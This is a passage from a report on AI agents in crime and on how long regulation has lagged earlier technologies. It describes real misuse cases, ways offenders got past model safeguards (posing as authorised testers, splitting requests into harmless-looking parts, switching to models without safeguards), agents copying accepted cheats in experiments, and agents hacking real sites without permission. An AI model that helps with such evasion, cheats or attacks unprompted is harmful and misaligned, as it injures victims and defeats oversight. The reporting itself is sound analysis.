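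Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early. When honest agents in the networks posted warnings, cheating reached only 12% after three rounds. In a team experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the record had no labels, but 82% did if it had already marked the cheat as accepted. In another experiment, on a swarm of research agents, about 24% audited fake proofs, warned others or filed complaints, according to tbreak, a technology site. These agents had no tools to stop the cheating, so their reports could help only if someone acted on them.

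The results also depend heavily on the model. About 80% of the agents in the study were copies of one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites research in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so these results aren't a reliable ranking of Anthropic and OpenAI.

A criminal who controls all the agents doesn't need contagion, because they can tell each one what to do. Contagion is a bigger problem for honest organisations whose agents read each other's work, since one bad example, whether accidental or planted, could spread through the group. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an incident outside an experiment in which contagion also seems to have happened, although the strength of the effect is unclear.

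### From the laboratory to the world

Nobody investigated the die-roll reports, and no competition authority was watching the pricing agents. Even a small chance of detection adds up over a long job. An agent with a 98% chance of following instructions at each step has a 67% chance of completing twenty steps. If a defender also has a 5% chance of noticing each step, the chance of finishing unnoticed falls to 24%.

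The response to detection matters even more. If the only penalty is a blocked account, the offender can open another and let the agent try again. At a 24% chance of success per attempt, nine attempts would give a better than 90% chance of succeeding at least once. An arrest, unlike a blocked account, prevents further attempts. Defences that only block attempts therefore become much less useful as attempts get cheaper, but identifying the offender probably doesn't.

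Laboratory results can also understate the danger. Köbis and colleagues passed on whatever instructions their participants wrote, but a real offender can rephrase a refused request or switch to another model. The participants also had only 25 cents to gain, and an offender with thousands of dollars at stake would put more effort into getting an agent to cooperate.

Agents also help defenders and lawful groups. They help software companies fix flaws before attackers find them, and they may make identity checks cheaper, as Shahidi and colleagues expect. Lawful groups probably gain more from cheap search and bargaining than criminals do, since they can advertise openly and sue partners who cheat. Hackenburg and colleagues make a similar point about persuasion, which could help a small charity compete with a rich one. These gains don't automatically make up for the harm, because the people who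 benefit may not be the people who were harmed.

Replacing accomplices seems the most likely of the three routes to matter for crime. Experiments support it directly, at least for individual tasks, and a person working alone with agents has no human accomplices who might inform on them. Better search doesn't remove that risk, and the collusion experiments mostly concern prices. But no experiment has tested whether one person with agents can carry out an entire crime that used to take a group, and the best evidence would be a police record of someone doing so.

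## Recorded cases of misuse

In October 2026, police in Seoul announced that they had caught seven people suspected of hacking about 90 organisations, including hospitals and universities, and stealing 8.2 million records. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seven arrested for using generative AI to hack 90 organizations* calls these South Korea's first arrests in a large AI-assisted hacking case. The group allegedly used AI tools on 60 of its targets, according to The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026).

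Police began investigating in June, after one of the victims complained. They arrested six suspects between July and September, and the alleged ringleader on 15 October. He reportedly started using generative AI heavily in August, which greatly expanded the hacking. If so, the operation grew while police were arresting the other suspects, which would be expected if agents were doing much of the technical work.

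The group still used people to press victims for payment. One accomplice recruited callers on Telegram, who phoned and texted employees of the hacked organisations. The group demanded about \$272,000 in total from 38 organisations, but only one paid, and it sent about \$226, according to Cybernews' *High risk, no reward*.

### Operations that one person could run

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in an extortion campaign that may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including emergency services. The agent looked for vulnerable systems, helped break into them, sorted the stolen data, worked out how much each victim could afford and wrote the ransom notes. Most demands were between \$75,000 and \$500,000. The criminal gave the agent standing instructions and claimed the work was authorised security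 testing. Anthropic found the campaign on its own service and banned the accounts. It named no victims, and the ransom notes it printed are simulated examples, so outsiders can check very little of the account.

Three months later, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the company attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that attacked about 30 organisations, and estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work on its own. Some of the attacks failed. Claude also made up results, so the operators had to check its output, according to Blaze Media's *'Unprecedented'*. The 80% to 90% is a share of tasks, which doesn't translate directly into a smaller staff, because the remaining tasks may still need an expert.

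By spring 2026, a single French-speaking hacktivist (a politically motivated hacker) was attacking European parties, media and think tanks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) counts 42 targets, at least 14 of which the hacktivist broke into. One break-in yielded about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The hacktivist directed a team of AI agents and also built a search engine for looking up a political movement's supporters by name. The campaign ran for a month on AI access stolen from other customers.

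The case with the most targets is also the best documented by outsiders. In October 2026, Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge found about two dozen unprotected installations of Cairn, a free agent program, that people were using maliciously. Through one of them, he watched a Chinese-speaking hacker's agents try to break into more than 1,200 websites and succeed at over 100 companies. NDTV published the Reuters account as *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*. The hacker's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long, and a successful break-in typically took the agents about 23 hours. Fagerland estimated that the tokens cost roughly \$5,000, or \$50 per success with the failures included, which is close to what AISI's laboratory attacks cost.

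Reuters independently identified the victims but could not establish how much data the hacker took. The farm equipment maker Deere said it had no sign that anyone had reached sensitive information, and the home appliance maker SharkNinja said the affected site held only product support pages. Victims have good reason to play down a breach, but a hundred break-ins like these may do less damage than one at a hospital.

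| Case | People | Targets | Break-ins | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion, 2025 | 1 | At least 17 | Not given separately | Anthropic's investigation |
| Espionage, 2025 | A state-linked group | About 30 | Some | Anthropic's monitoring |
| Hacktivist, 2026 | 1 | 42 | At least 14 | Anthropic's investigation |
| Seoul gang, 2025–2026 | 7 | At least 90 | About 90 (alleged) | A victim's complaint |
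| Chinese-speaking hacker, 2026 | 1 | Over 1,200 | Over 100 | An unprotected installation |

In 1988, long before agents existed, a student named Robert Morris attacked thousands of computers with a single self-copying program. Such a program does the same thing everywhere. Fagerland, by contrast, watched agents fail against a large company's main application, search for related systems, find a forgotten control panel and spend hours working out how to exploit it. Such persistence used to take a skilled person's time at every target.

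### Do the operators still need skill?

Anthropic argues that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks. But Cisco Talos, a security research group, has observed that some of the people it follows get poor results from AI and can hardly improve what they have built, while sophisticated attackers gain a great deal.

The cases fit Cisco Talos's view somewhat better, because agents so far seem to have replaced more of the labour than of the expertise. The alleged ringleader in Seoul had worked in penetration testing (attacking systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses). Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking espionage team that targeted roughly fifty organisations and included two undergraduates, but one of the two had been an intern at a security company.

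Attackers were using ARTEX, a free AI agent program for penetration testing, within a month or so of its release in July 2026. The developer withdrew it on 8 October, but copies kept circulating. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 installations exposed to the internet, according to NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat*, though not all of them were necessarily used for crime. The FBI warned on 13 November that ARTEX let people with minimal expertise attack many organisations at once, and that some intrusions had gone from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that attackers mostly ran it on DeepSeek's Flash models, which were cheap and showed no visible safeguards when the user described the work as testing.

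ARTEX has since been linked to more serious cases. On 4 December the *New York Times* reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of using it to breach several US government agencies, including networks used by the CIA and FBI, according to Khaleej Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). Beijing denies such allegations.

People also direct these attacks less than they did. IBTimes UK's *Google Confirms AI Ran Cyberattack With Almost No Human Intervention* notes that in September, Google said it had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack on real targets. Two months later, Google announced one in which Russian-speaking hackers had set up agents that compared software before and after each security fix, worked out what the fix had repaired, and wrote an exploit with no person involved. The targets were French media, entertainment and education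 websites, according to the Ukrainian outlet Інше ТВ's *У Google заявили про першу в історії повністю автоматизовану кібератаку* (2026). The attack was fully automated only in finding and exploiting the flaws, since people still built the system. Google also found that such tools sacrifice stealth for speed and leave traces that make them easier to spot, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026).

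### Fraud, surveillance and propaganda

Some of the largest savings in labour are outside hacking. Anthropic found that a Chinese app studio had built more than 20 dating apps on which Claude ran most of the profiles. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 invented personas sent about 2.36 million messages and talked to at least 25,000 real users, who paid to keep chatting. Sending that many messages by hand would have taken about 350 typists, each writing one a minute for eight hours a day. As in Seoul, people still did the parts of the deception that called for a human voice or face. The studio hired them for live video calls and social media follows, and mixed them into the feed at about one for every three personas.

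In Mali, a lone consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, covering roughly 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. The agency can use it to generate a dossier on any phone number without a court order. This may be the most harmful case, and the consultant needed no gang because the state supplied the access. Nobody asked the engineers who might once have refused such work or leaked it.

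Propagandists have gained less from AI. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, and more than 250 fake accounts commented on them. Hardly any real readers responded. The operations in Anthropic's report that reached a real audience mostly used state radio and television, which they had before AI. This agrees with the experiments on persuasion, in which AI could change people's minds once it had their attention but couldn't attract that attention.

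### Looking for a break in the crime figures

Counting targets as victims makes an attack look larger than it was. In one ARTEX attack, on customers of the backup service ConnectWise, the attackers tried to get into more than 2,250 organisations, and the security firm Huntress identified at least 162 that they compromised, or about 7%, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that the attack had enabled access to more than 2,250. A Chinese espionage group that used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations got into at least nine. The Chinese-speaking hacker got into about 8% of targets. At these rates, there are more than ten targets for every organisation compromised.

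Crime totals avoid this problem because they are based on victims' reports. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded losses of \$4.2 billion in 2020 and \$16.6 billion in 2024. Complaints rose only from about 792,000 to 860,000, so the average loss per complaint rose from roughly \$5,300 to \$19,300. Total losses were already growing by about 41% a year before agents were in common use, so they would have to grow much faster in a later year to suggest a break from this trend. Most of the cases here took place in 2026, and totals for that year won't be out until 2027.

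Even then, a break in the trend might not show. If 1,000 lone operators each took \$500,000 a year with agents, they would add \$500 million, or 3% of the losses in 2024. Losses grew by about eight times that amount between 2023 and 2024. Victims also rarely know whether an agent wrote the message that fooled them, so police can't easily sort the complaints by tool. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that criminals and state-backed groups were using AI, but that its effect on the overall scale and severity of attacks was uncertain.

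### Accidents caused by agents

In the summer of 2026, an agent linked to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, apparently without any criminal aim. Nolan (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents had reached at least 12 more websites. According to the newsletter AInauten, AISI has also found agents running on OpenAI and Anthropic models that tried to hack real targets without permission.

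These incidents are evidence that agents can attack real systems unprompted. Counting them as misuse would make criminals look more active than they are, and they have no bearing on how many people a crime needs. The remedies also differ. The threat of prison may deter a fraudster but not a misdirected agent, so the agent's operator has to restrict which networks and passwords it can access.

### What threat reports leave out

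Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel it has found and "aren't typical misuse." Nobody can calculate a rate of misuse from such a collection, or tell whether a longer report reflects more crime or more investigators. The company also has a commercial interest in seeming powerful and vigilant. The National (2026) quotes one social media user's complaint that Anthropic makes claims nobody can verify and that the media repeat them without question.

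The complaint is fair for only some of the cases. For several operations, Anthropic published internet addresses and domain names that other companies can look for in their own records. Microsoft had separately described the hotel Wi-Fi attacks that Anthropic attributes to a Russian espionage group. Anthropic also reports its own failures. For example, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian user, but its safeguards worked less well once the user split the job into innocent-looking pieces.

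A developer sees only what happens on its own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that offenders combine AI with ordinary websites and accounts, and may use different models at different stages. The dating app studio used one company's model for conversation and others for pictures and suggested replies, so each company saw only part of the operation. Anthropic can no longer observe influence campaigns once they launch. In the Mali case, it banned the consultant's account, but the finished platform runs on local models and still works.

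Attackers who run their own models can stay out of developers' records. In November 2026, the security company Acronis described a Taiwanese operator who used 12 agents against hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. Commercial models helped with the infrastructure but refused to carry out attacks, so the operator turned to weaker models on rented chips. The agents took data from three of 45 Thai universities. Acronis found the operation because the operator had misconfigured a server, according to Cybernews' *Single hacker uses 12 AI agents to launch global cyberattacks*. Fagerland's discovery depended on a similar mistake. Nobody knows what proportion of operators make such mistakes, so the total number of operators can't be estimated from the cases found this way.

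### Why no disaster is on record

None of these operations killed large numbers of people or shut down essential services for long. One possible reason is that agents can't yet do the hardest parts, especially physical ones. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket, then test-fired the rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why. Anthropic also found that scientists in countries where it doesn't offer Claude were using it for biological research that could also help develop weapons, but it did not claim that the scientists meant harm or that an attack was near.

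Defenders may also have prevented some of the damage. In May, Google reported that criminals had planned a wide-scale attack using a previously unknown flaw and an exploit probably written with AI, and that it may have stopped them by discovering the exploit. Or perhaps few people want to cause a disaster. Most of the criminals in these cases wanted money, and extortion works only if the victim survives to pay. Spies usually want to go unnoticed, so their most damaging operations may not be public yet.

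The record is also short, covering roughly the four months since attackers took up ARTEX. If disasters happened at random at a steady rate and everyone would notice one, four months without any would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of up to nine a year. Ruling out a rate above one a year would take three years without a disaster.

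## How long rules took to follow earlier technologies

Governments have often regulated a dangerous technology only after it killed people. AI agents have not yet caused a comparable disaster, so lawmakers must either act early or wait for more evidence.

### Why good rules tend to come late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that governments tend to go wrong whether they act early or wait. While a technology is new, a government could change it fairly easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, firms and users depend on the technology and resist change. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes the first half of Collingridge's best-known sentence: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma.

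Vermeer (2024) writes in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* that the internet's early designers could perhaps have made censorship harder by building a different system for matching website names to addresses. Few people saw the need then, and changing the system now would be far more expensive.

The legal scholar Gary Marchant and others describe a different difficulty, the "pacing problem", in which technology changes faster than legislatures, agencies and courts can respond. A legislature that could pass a law in a week would have no pacing problem, but it still wouldn't know which uses of a new technology would turn out to be harmful. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) notes that scholars who study science and society regularly invoke Collingridge's dilemma. The dilemma can support an argument for acting early, but it is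 equally a reason to expect early rules to be wrong.

Later experience has been less bleak than Collingridge's argument suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, observes that new technologies often do harm in familiar ways. A new engine emits known pollutants, for example, so regulators can predict much of the damage. They usually act late, after millions of polluting cars are on the road, but they do catch up. Acting late is good enough only if people and nature can recover from the damage already done.

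### When existing law is enough, and when early rules misfire

Critics of the pacing problem say that new technologies often don't need new laws. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, objects to the picture of a race between law and technology, because neither is a single thing with a measurable speed. Nobody had to rewrite the law for the electric can opener. Where a technology does cause legal trouble, Bennett Moses finds four kinds:

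- People can do something new that needs its own law, as with railway traffic.
- Nobody is sure how an existing rule applies.
- An existing rule covers too much or too little.
- The reason for an existing rule has disappeared.

Existing laws already cover much misuse of agents, so it causes none of these problems. Breaking into a hospital's computers was a crime before agents existed, and the police in Seoul didn't need an AI law to arrest the alleged hackers.

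*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) goes further and argues that courts adapt general law to new technologies better than legislatures can. It argues that early legislation relies on poor forecasts and can lead to biased enforcement or to rules that serve the industry they regulate. But courts have left gaps too. Software companies settle most disputes through the licence terms that users accept, and CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking* quotes legal scholars who knew of no court that had treated a failure to write reasonably secure software as professional negligence. General law also mostly punishes or compensates after the event, so it is much less useful when the police can't identify the offender or when the damage is more than anyone could pay for.

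Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 is the standard example of a bad early rule. It required a person with a red flag to walk ahead of any self-propelled road vehicle. Parliament wrote it for heavy steam engines, but it applied to early cars until 1896. AEI, an American think tank, suggests that the flag also kept pedestrians from learning to cope with the fast vehicles they would face once the rule was gone.

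### Four dates for eight technologies

These are the main US dates for eight technologies. "Wide use" means the first mass-market product or the nearest equivalent.

| Technology | Invention | Wide use | First binding national rule | Effective enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats | 1787 | 1807 (regular service) | 1838 | 1871 |
| Cars | 1885 | 1908 (Ford Model T) | 1966 | 1968 |
| Aircraft | 1903 | 1919 (cheap war-surplus planes) | 1926 | 1927 |
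| Nuclear power | 1942 | 1957 (first commercial plant) | 1946 | 1975 |
| Computer crime | Mid-1960s (telephone hacking) | 1977 (home computers) | 1984 | 1990 |
| Recombinant DNA | 1973 | 1982 (insulin) | 1976, for federally funded work | 1976, for the same work |
| DNA synthesis | 1970 | About 2000 (genes by mail order) | None by early 2026 | None by early 2026 |
| Consumer drones | 1917 (pilotless aircraft) | 2010 | 2015 | 2024 |

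The last column involves the most judgement. For nuclear power, 1975 is the year an independent safety regulator began work, although the government had controlled reactors since 1946. Drone owners had to register from 2015, but it was 2024 before the authorities started enforcing a rule that drones broadcast their identity in flight.

The lag depends heavily on the starting point. The median time to the first binding national rule is about 37 years from invention but 7 years from wide use. For nuclear power and recombinant DNA, the rule came before wide use. The median time from wide use to effective enforcement, which is closest to governance lag as defined earlier, is about 16 years. These medians count DNA synthesis as still without a binding national rule. Because they cover only eight technologies, they are useful for comparing starting points but not for predicting anything about AI.

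The measured lag also depends on which country and which rule one picks. The first national car safety law in the United States came 81 years after the car, although individual states had set speed limits long before. Britain's red flag rule came 20 years before the car. *Exploring Known Unknowns in the AI Regulatory Landscape*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counts 58 years from the first telephone patent to the creation of the Federal Communications Commission in 1934. But Congress put telephone companies under federal regulation in 1910, which makes the lag 34 years. The post also counts 55 years from the first flight to a dedicated aviation agency, but Congress created the Civil Aeronautics Authority in 1938, 35 years after that flight.

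Lags are shortest when counted from a disaster. A government can then act within weeks, though it may have let the risk grow for years. In July 1852, the steamboat *Henry Clay*, carrying about 500 passengers and two lifeboats, was wrecked while racing a rival on the Hudson River, and at least 70 people died. Congress passed a stricter steamboat law 33 days later. In May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes in the "Flash Crash", which drew attention to high-frequency trading, the automated buying and selling of shares in fractions of a second. The Securities and Exchange Commission published new rules for halting trading 35 days later. According to *Regulatory lags for New Technology [2013 notes]*, such trading had been possible since 1998 and had grown dramatically from 2005.

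### Why the first steamboat law failed

The steamboat laws show how long enforcement can lag behind a rule. Congress passed the first in 1838, shortly after all four boilers of the *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati, leaving about 150 people dead or missing. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review note, describes what went wrong. The Act required inspectors to check that boilers were "safe" and that boats carried "suitable" lifeboats, but didn't define either word. The local judges who appointed the inspectors mostly knew little about steam engines. The Act also barred anyone with a financial interest in building steamboats from serving as an inspector, which excluded most experts.

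The 1852 Act was much more specific. It listed the permitted boiler materials, required inspectors to test boilers with water under pressure, and required pilots and engineers to pass an exam. But local officials still did the inspections. In April 1865, a badly repaired boiler exploded on the *Sultana*, which was carrying more than 2,400 people, far more than it was built for. An estimated 1,700 died. The boiler did not meet the 1852 rules, so stricter rules alone would probably not have helped. In 1871, Congress created a national inspection service with qualified inspectors, who could also limit the number of passengers.

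The first steamboat law came in 1838, 31 years after regular service began. A working inspection system took another 33 years, so more than half of the delay came after the first law.

### How recombinant DNA got rules in three years

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join pieces of DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that a modified microbe could escape and cause cancer. In 1974, leading researchers called for a pause in the riskiest experiments, and university and industry laboratories complied.

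In February 1975, about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that the work could resume with precautions. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued the first official guidelines in June 1976 (Congressional Research Service, 1982). They came about three years after the technique appeared and well before anyone sold a product made with it.

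*Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Talbot, 1983) describes rules that assigned each type of experiment a required level of physical containment, such as a sealed laboratory, and of biological containment, such as a strain of bacteria too weak to survive outside. A national committee of scientists and laypeople oversaw the system along with local committees.

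NIH could act this quickly largely because it didn't need a new law. The guidelines bound only the researchers it funded, but few laboratories could do the work and many of them relied on NIH grants. The researchers also had selfish reasons to cooperate. *Exploring Known Unknowns in the AI Regulatory Landscape* mentions that they feared lawsuits and knew Congress was already considering legislation.

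It is harder to tell how much the guidelines improved safety. None of the feared disasters happened, which could mean that the precautions worked, that the risk was tiny, or that everyone was lucky. The organisers also kept biological weapons off the agenda, so the meeting could not restrain weapons research. Five Soviet scientists attended and joined the consensus, according to Vermeer, but the Soviet weapons programme later used recombinant DNA.

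It also depends on members reporting one another. In 2018, a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first babies with edited genes, in breach of Chinese regulations. Other researchers had known about the project and hadn't stopped it. A court later sentenced the scientist to three years in prison.

Rules for DNA synthesis, in which companies make DNA to order, have come much more slowly, although it belongs to the same science. Companies can check each order against a database of known toxins and dangerous microbes, but *Exploring Known Unknowns in the AI Regulatory Landscape* found no binding American rule requiring this. In one experiment, researchers used AI to redesign known toxins, and the worst screening program caught only 23% of the new versions. After the companies updated their software, detection rose to as much as 97%. Companies could fix the problem without a law, but a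 customer looking for weak screening could still choose a supplier that hadn't updated its software.

### How encryption escaped export controls

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s, it was mostly a government matter. Then academics invented public-key encryption, which lets two people communicate secretly without first exchanging a secret key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, worried that the technique would spread abroad. It tried and failed to stop the National Science Foundation from funding such research. It also warned the organisers of an academic conference that they might be breaking arms export law.

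The government's export rules already covered encryption as a munition when public-key encryption appeared. After the NSA began discussing its concerns openly in 1979, the government had some agreement from academics for a few years. That agreement collapsed as banks, shops and hospitals went online and needed strong encryption too.

The rules limited the strength of the encryption that companies could sell abroad. In the early 1990s, the usual limit for mass-market software was a 40-bit key, which allows $2^{40}$, or about 1.1 trillion, keys. A computer trying a million keys a second would test them all in about 13 days. With a 128-bit key, it would need $2^{88}$ times as long. Anyone who wanted real security therefore had a strong reason to get the unrestricted version.

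Encryption was easy to get because it is only software. In 1991, the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon appeared abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996. That year, a National Academies report concluded that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages. Court cases also weakened the export controls, and by January 2000 the government had removed most of them.

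Vermeer thinks the controls probably did slow the worldwide spread of strong encryption, but the people the NSA worried about most could still get it. American software companies lost sales to foreign competitors. Engineers also built the weak export versions into technical standards, where they were still causing security holes more than 20 years later. The controls therefore delayed ordinary users more than the determined ones a government would most want to delay.

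### What the faster cases had in common

Recombinant DNA, nuclear power and aircraft all had rules within about 25 years of invention and within ten years of wide use. Four features seem to have helped:

- **Few suppliers.** A handful of laboratories or companies could do the work, so officials knew whom to regulate.
- **Equipment that could be inspected.** An official can visit a reactor or an aircraft hangar, and neither can be copied overnight.
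- **Visible harm.** Plane crashes made headlines, and the aviation industry itself asked for federal safety rules because nervous passengers were bad for business.
- **A professional community.** Scientists and pilots had reputations and licences to lose.

None of these is essential. Recombinant DNA had harmed nobody when NIH acted. Steamboats caused visible harm and had boilers that anyone could inspect, yet proper enforcement began only 64 years after regular service did. Enforcement probably took so long because no agency had the money, staff and legal power to act. NIH and the Securities and Exchange Commission already existed when they were needed, while Congress had to create steamboat inspection from scratch.

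*Social Control of Technological Risks* also describes a technology as hard to control when its effects depend mainly on how people choose to use it, as with smartphones, or when its name covers so many different things that any rule is likely to apply to too many or too few of them, as with AI. General-purpose agents have both problems.

Closed models still share some features with the faster cases. A few companies run them, in data centres that are at least as easy to find as a biology laboratory. An open-weight model is much more like PGP, since anyone can copy it. Vermeer likewise suggests that the approach taken to genetic engineering might suit AI that is accessible but very risky, and advises caution about repeating the approach taken to encryption.

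### Why there is no reliable average

Nobody appears to have built a systematic dataset of how long rules take to follow new technologies. *Exploring Known Unknowns in the AI Regulatory Landscape* found no standard way to measure the lag and no peer-reviewed study that uses a consistent method to compare AI with earlier technologies. It proposes recording three dates: when a technology first shows some ability, when a government formally recognises that ability, and when a binding rule takes effect. These dates would at least distinguish governments that fail to notice a problem from those that notice it but do nothing.

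The informal estimates are rough. *Regulatory lags for New Technology [2013 notes]* puts the lag for hacking at about 30 years, but it dates telephone hacking to the mid-1960s and the first big police operation to 1990, a gap of about 25 years. Home computers had been on sale for only 13 years by then.

There is better evidence on how long agencies take to write regulations once a law has passed. PoliSciData, which summarises political science research, describes a large study that matched American laws with the regulations that followed. Agencies tended to act quickly when Congress expressly ordered them to write a rule. When Congress left the choice to them, the timing depended more on their own priorities. This helps explain delays after a law passes, but not the time between a technology's arrival and the law.

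Without a full dataset, the choice of cases can easily determine the answer. Suppose ten technologies got rules after 5 years and another ten still have none after 50. A list of rules would show an average lag of 5 years, because it would leave out the unregulated half. A list of famous disasters would overstate the lag, because people remember disasters like the *Sultana* better than risks that inspectors removed. Nearly all eight technologies in the table are famous, and the dates are American. Britain passed an aviation law in 1920, six years before the United States. A fairer sample would start with every invention from a given period that experts then considered dangerous, whether or not anyone ever regulated it.

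## How fast rules for AI have arrived

The European Union's AI Act will take more than seven years from proposal to full application. One part of it, a ban on apps that undress people in photographs, began to apply ten and a half months after lawmakers publicly called for it. As with earlier technologies, the lag depends on the rule and the starting date chosen.

### The EU AI Act

| Step | Date | Months since proposal |
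|---|---|---|
| The European Commission proposes the Act | April 2021 | 0 |
| The Act enters into force | August 2024 | 40 |
| Bans on the most harmful uses apply | February 2025 | 46 |
| Duties for general-purpose models apply | August 2025 | 52 |
| The Commission can enforce those duties | August 2026 | 64 |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems apply | December 2027 | 80 |
| Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products apply | August 2028 | 88 |

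The last two dates come from a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, those used in areas such as hiring, education and policing. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were originally due on 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the Commission proposed the amendment on 19 November 2025 and that it took effect eight months later, on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

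The proposal is a poor date from which to measure the delay for general-purpose models, because lawmakers added the rules for them only late in the negotiations (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). Those duties began to apply 32 months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and became enforceable after 44 months. Measured against OpenAI's extension of Dots to its \$20 plan in December 2026, enforceability came four months early. That comparison is more relevant to ordinary consumers than to victims of misuse, since criminals were already using agents in 2025.

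### Why one ban took less than a year

In early 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, generated fake nude images of real people. Dutch News' *EU parliament calls for ban on AI nudity-generating apps* (2026) cites an estimate of three million sexualised images in less than two weeks. On 15 January, 57 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to ban such "nudification" apps, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026). The Commission was supposed to review the AI Act's list of banned uses every year, but it had missed its first deadline in August 2025.

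According to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the ban came from an amendment by the Greens/EFA group, and Parliament adopted its position in March by 569 votes to 45. The Commission's Omnibus proposal had not included the ban. Parliament and the national governments reached a deal on 7 May, and the ban applied from 2 December.

Lawmakers could move quickly because they already had a bill in progress that needed to pass before August, and hardly anyone wanted to defend the apps. A proposal that needs its own bill, or that large companies oppose, would probably take much longer. The count also starts with a scandal, but apps of this kind had been available since at least 2019, and the lag from then is over seven years.

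Authorities using older laws acted even faster. In January, the Commission opened an investigation of Grok under the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms. By March, a Dutch court had ordered the app disabled in the Netherlands.

The ban has had little visible effect so far. On its first day, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites in the EU were still accessible, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Offenders face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission immediately asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing about nudification apps on their services.

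### American states and the attempts to override them

The United States has no comparable federal law, so states have written their own. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026, a year after its sponsor introduced the bill. The effort took nearly two years if it includes the same sponsor's stricter bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. Both laws require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Gardhouse and colleagues note that this focus on large developers may miss capable agents from smaller companies.

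Federal officials and some members of Congress have tried repeatedly to override state AI laws:

| Date | Attempt | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, in a budget bill | The Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| December 2025 | Executive order creating a task force to sue states and withholding some broadband money | The Justice Department has joined a suit against Colorado |
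| March 2026 | White House outline for a national standard | Not law |
| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission statement that federal rules override conflicting state ones | Still a proposal |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, a House bill | Not law; a sponsor is rewriting the override |

The main sources for these steps are Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) and *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). None of the attempts has become a statute, but they may still have changed state law. Colorado passed an AI Act in 2024, which Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department challenged in court. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a weaker replacement that relies mainly on notices to the public.

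In June, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) described an early draft of the FRONTIER Act. The latest outline would let stricter state laws stand. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) covered a debate where a Republican state lawmaker from Utah objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI." If open-weight models trail closed ones by four to ten months, in three years they could catch up with three to nine successive generations of closed models while states could not respond.

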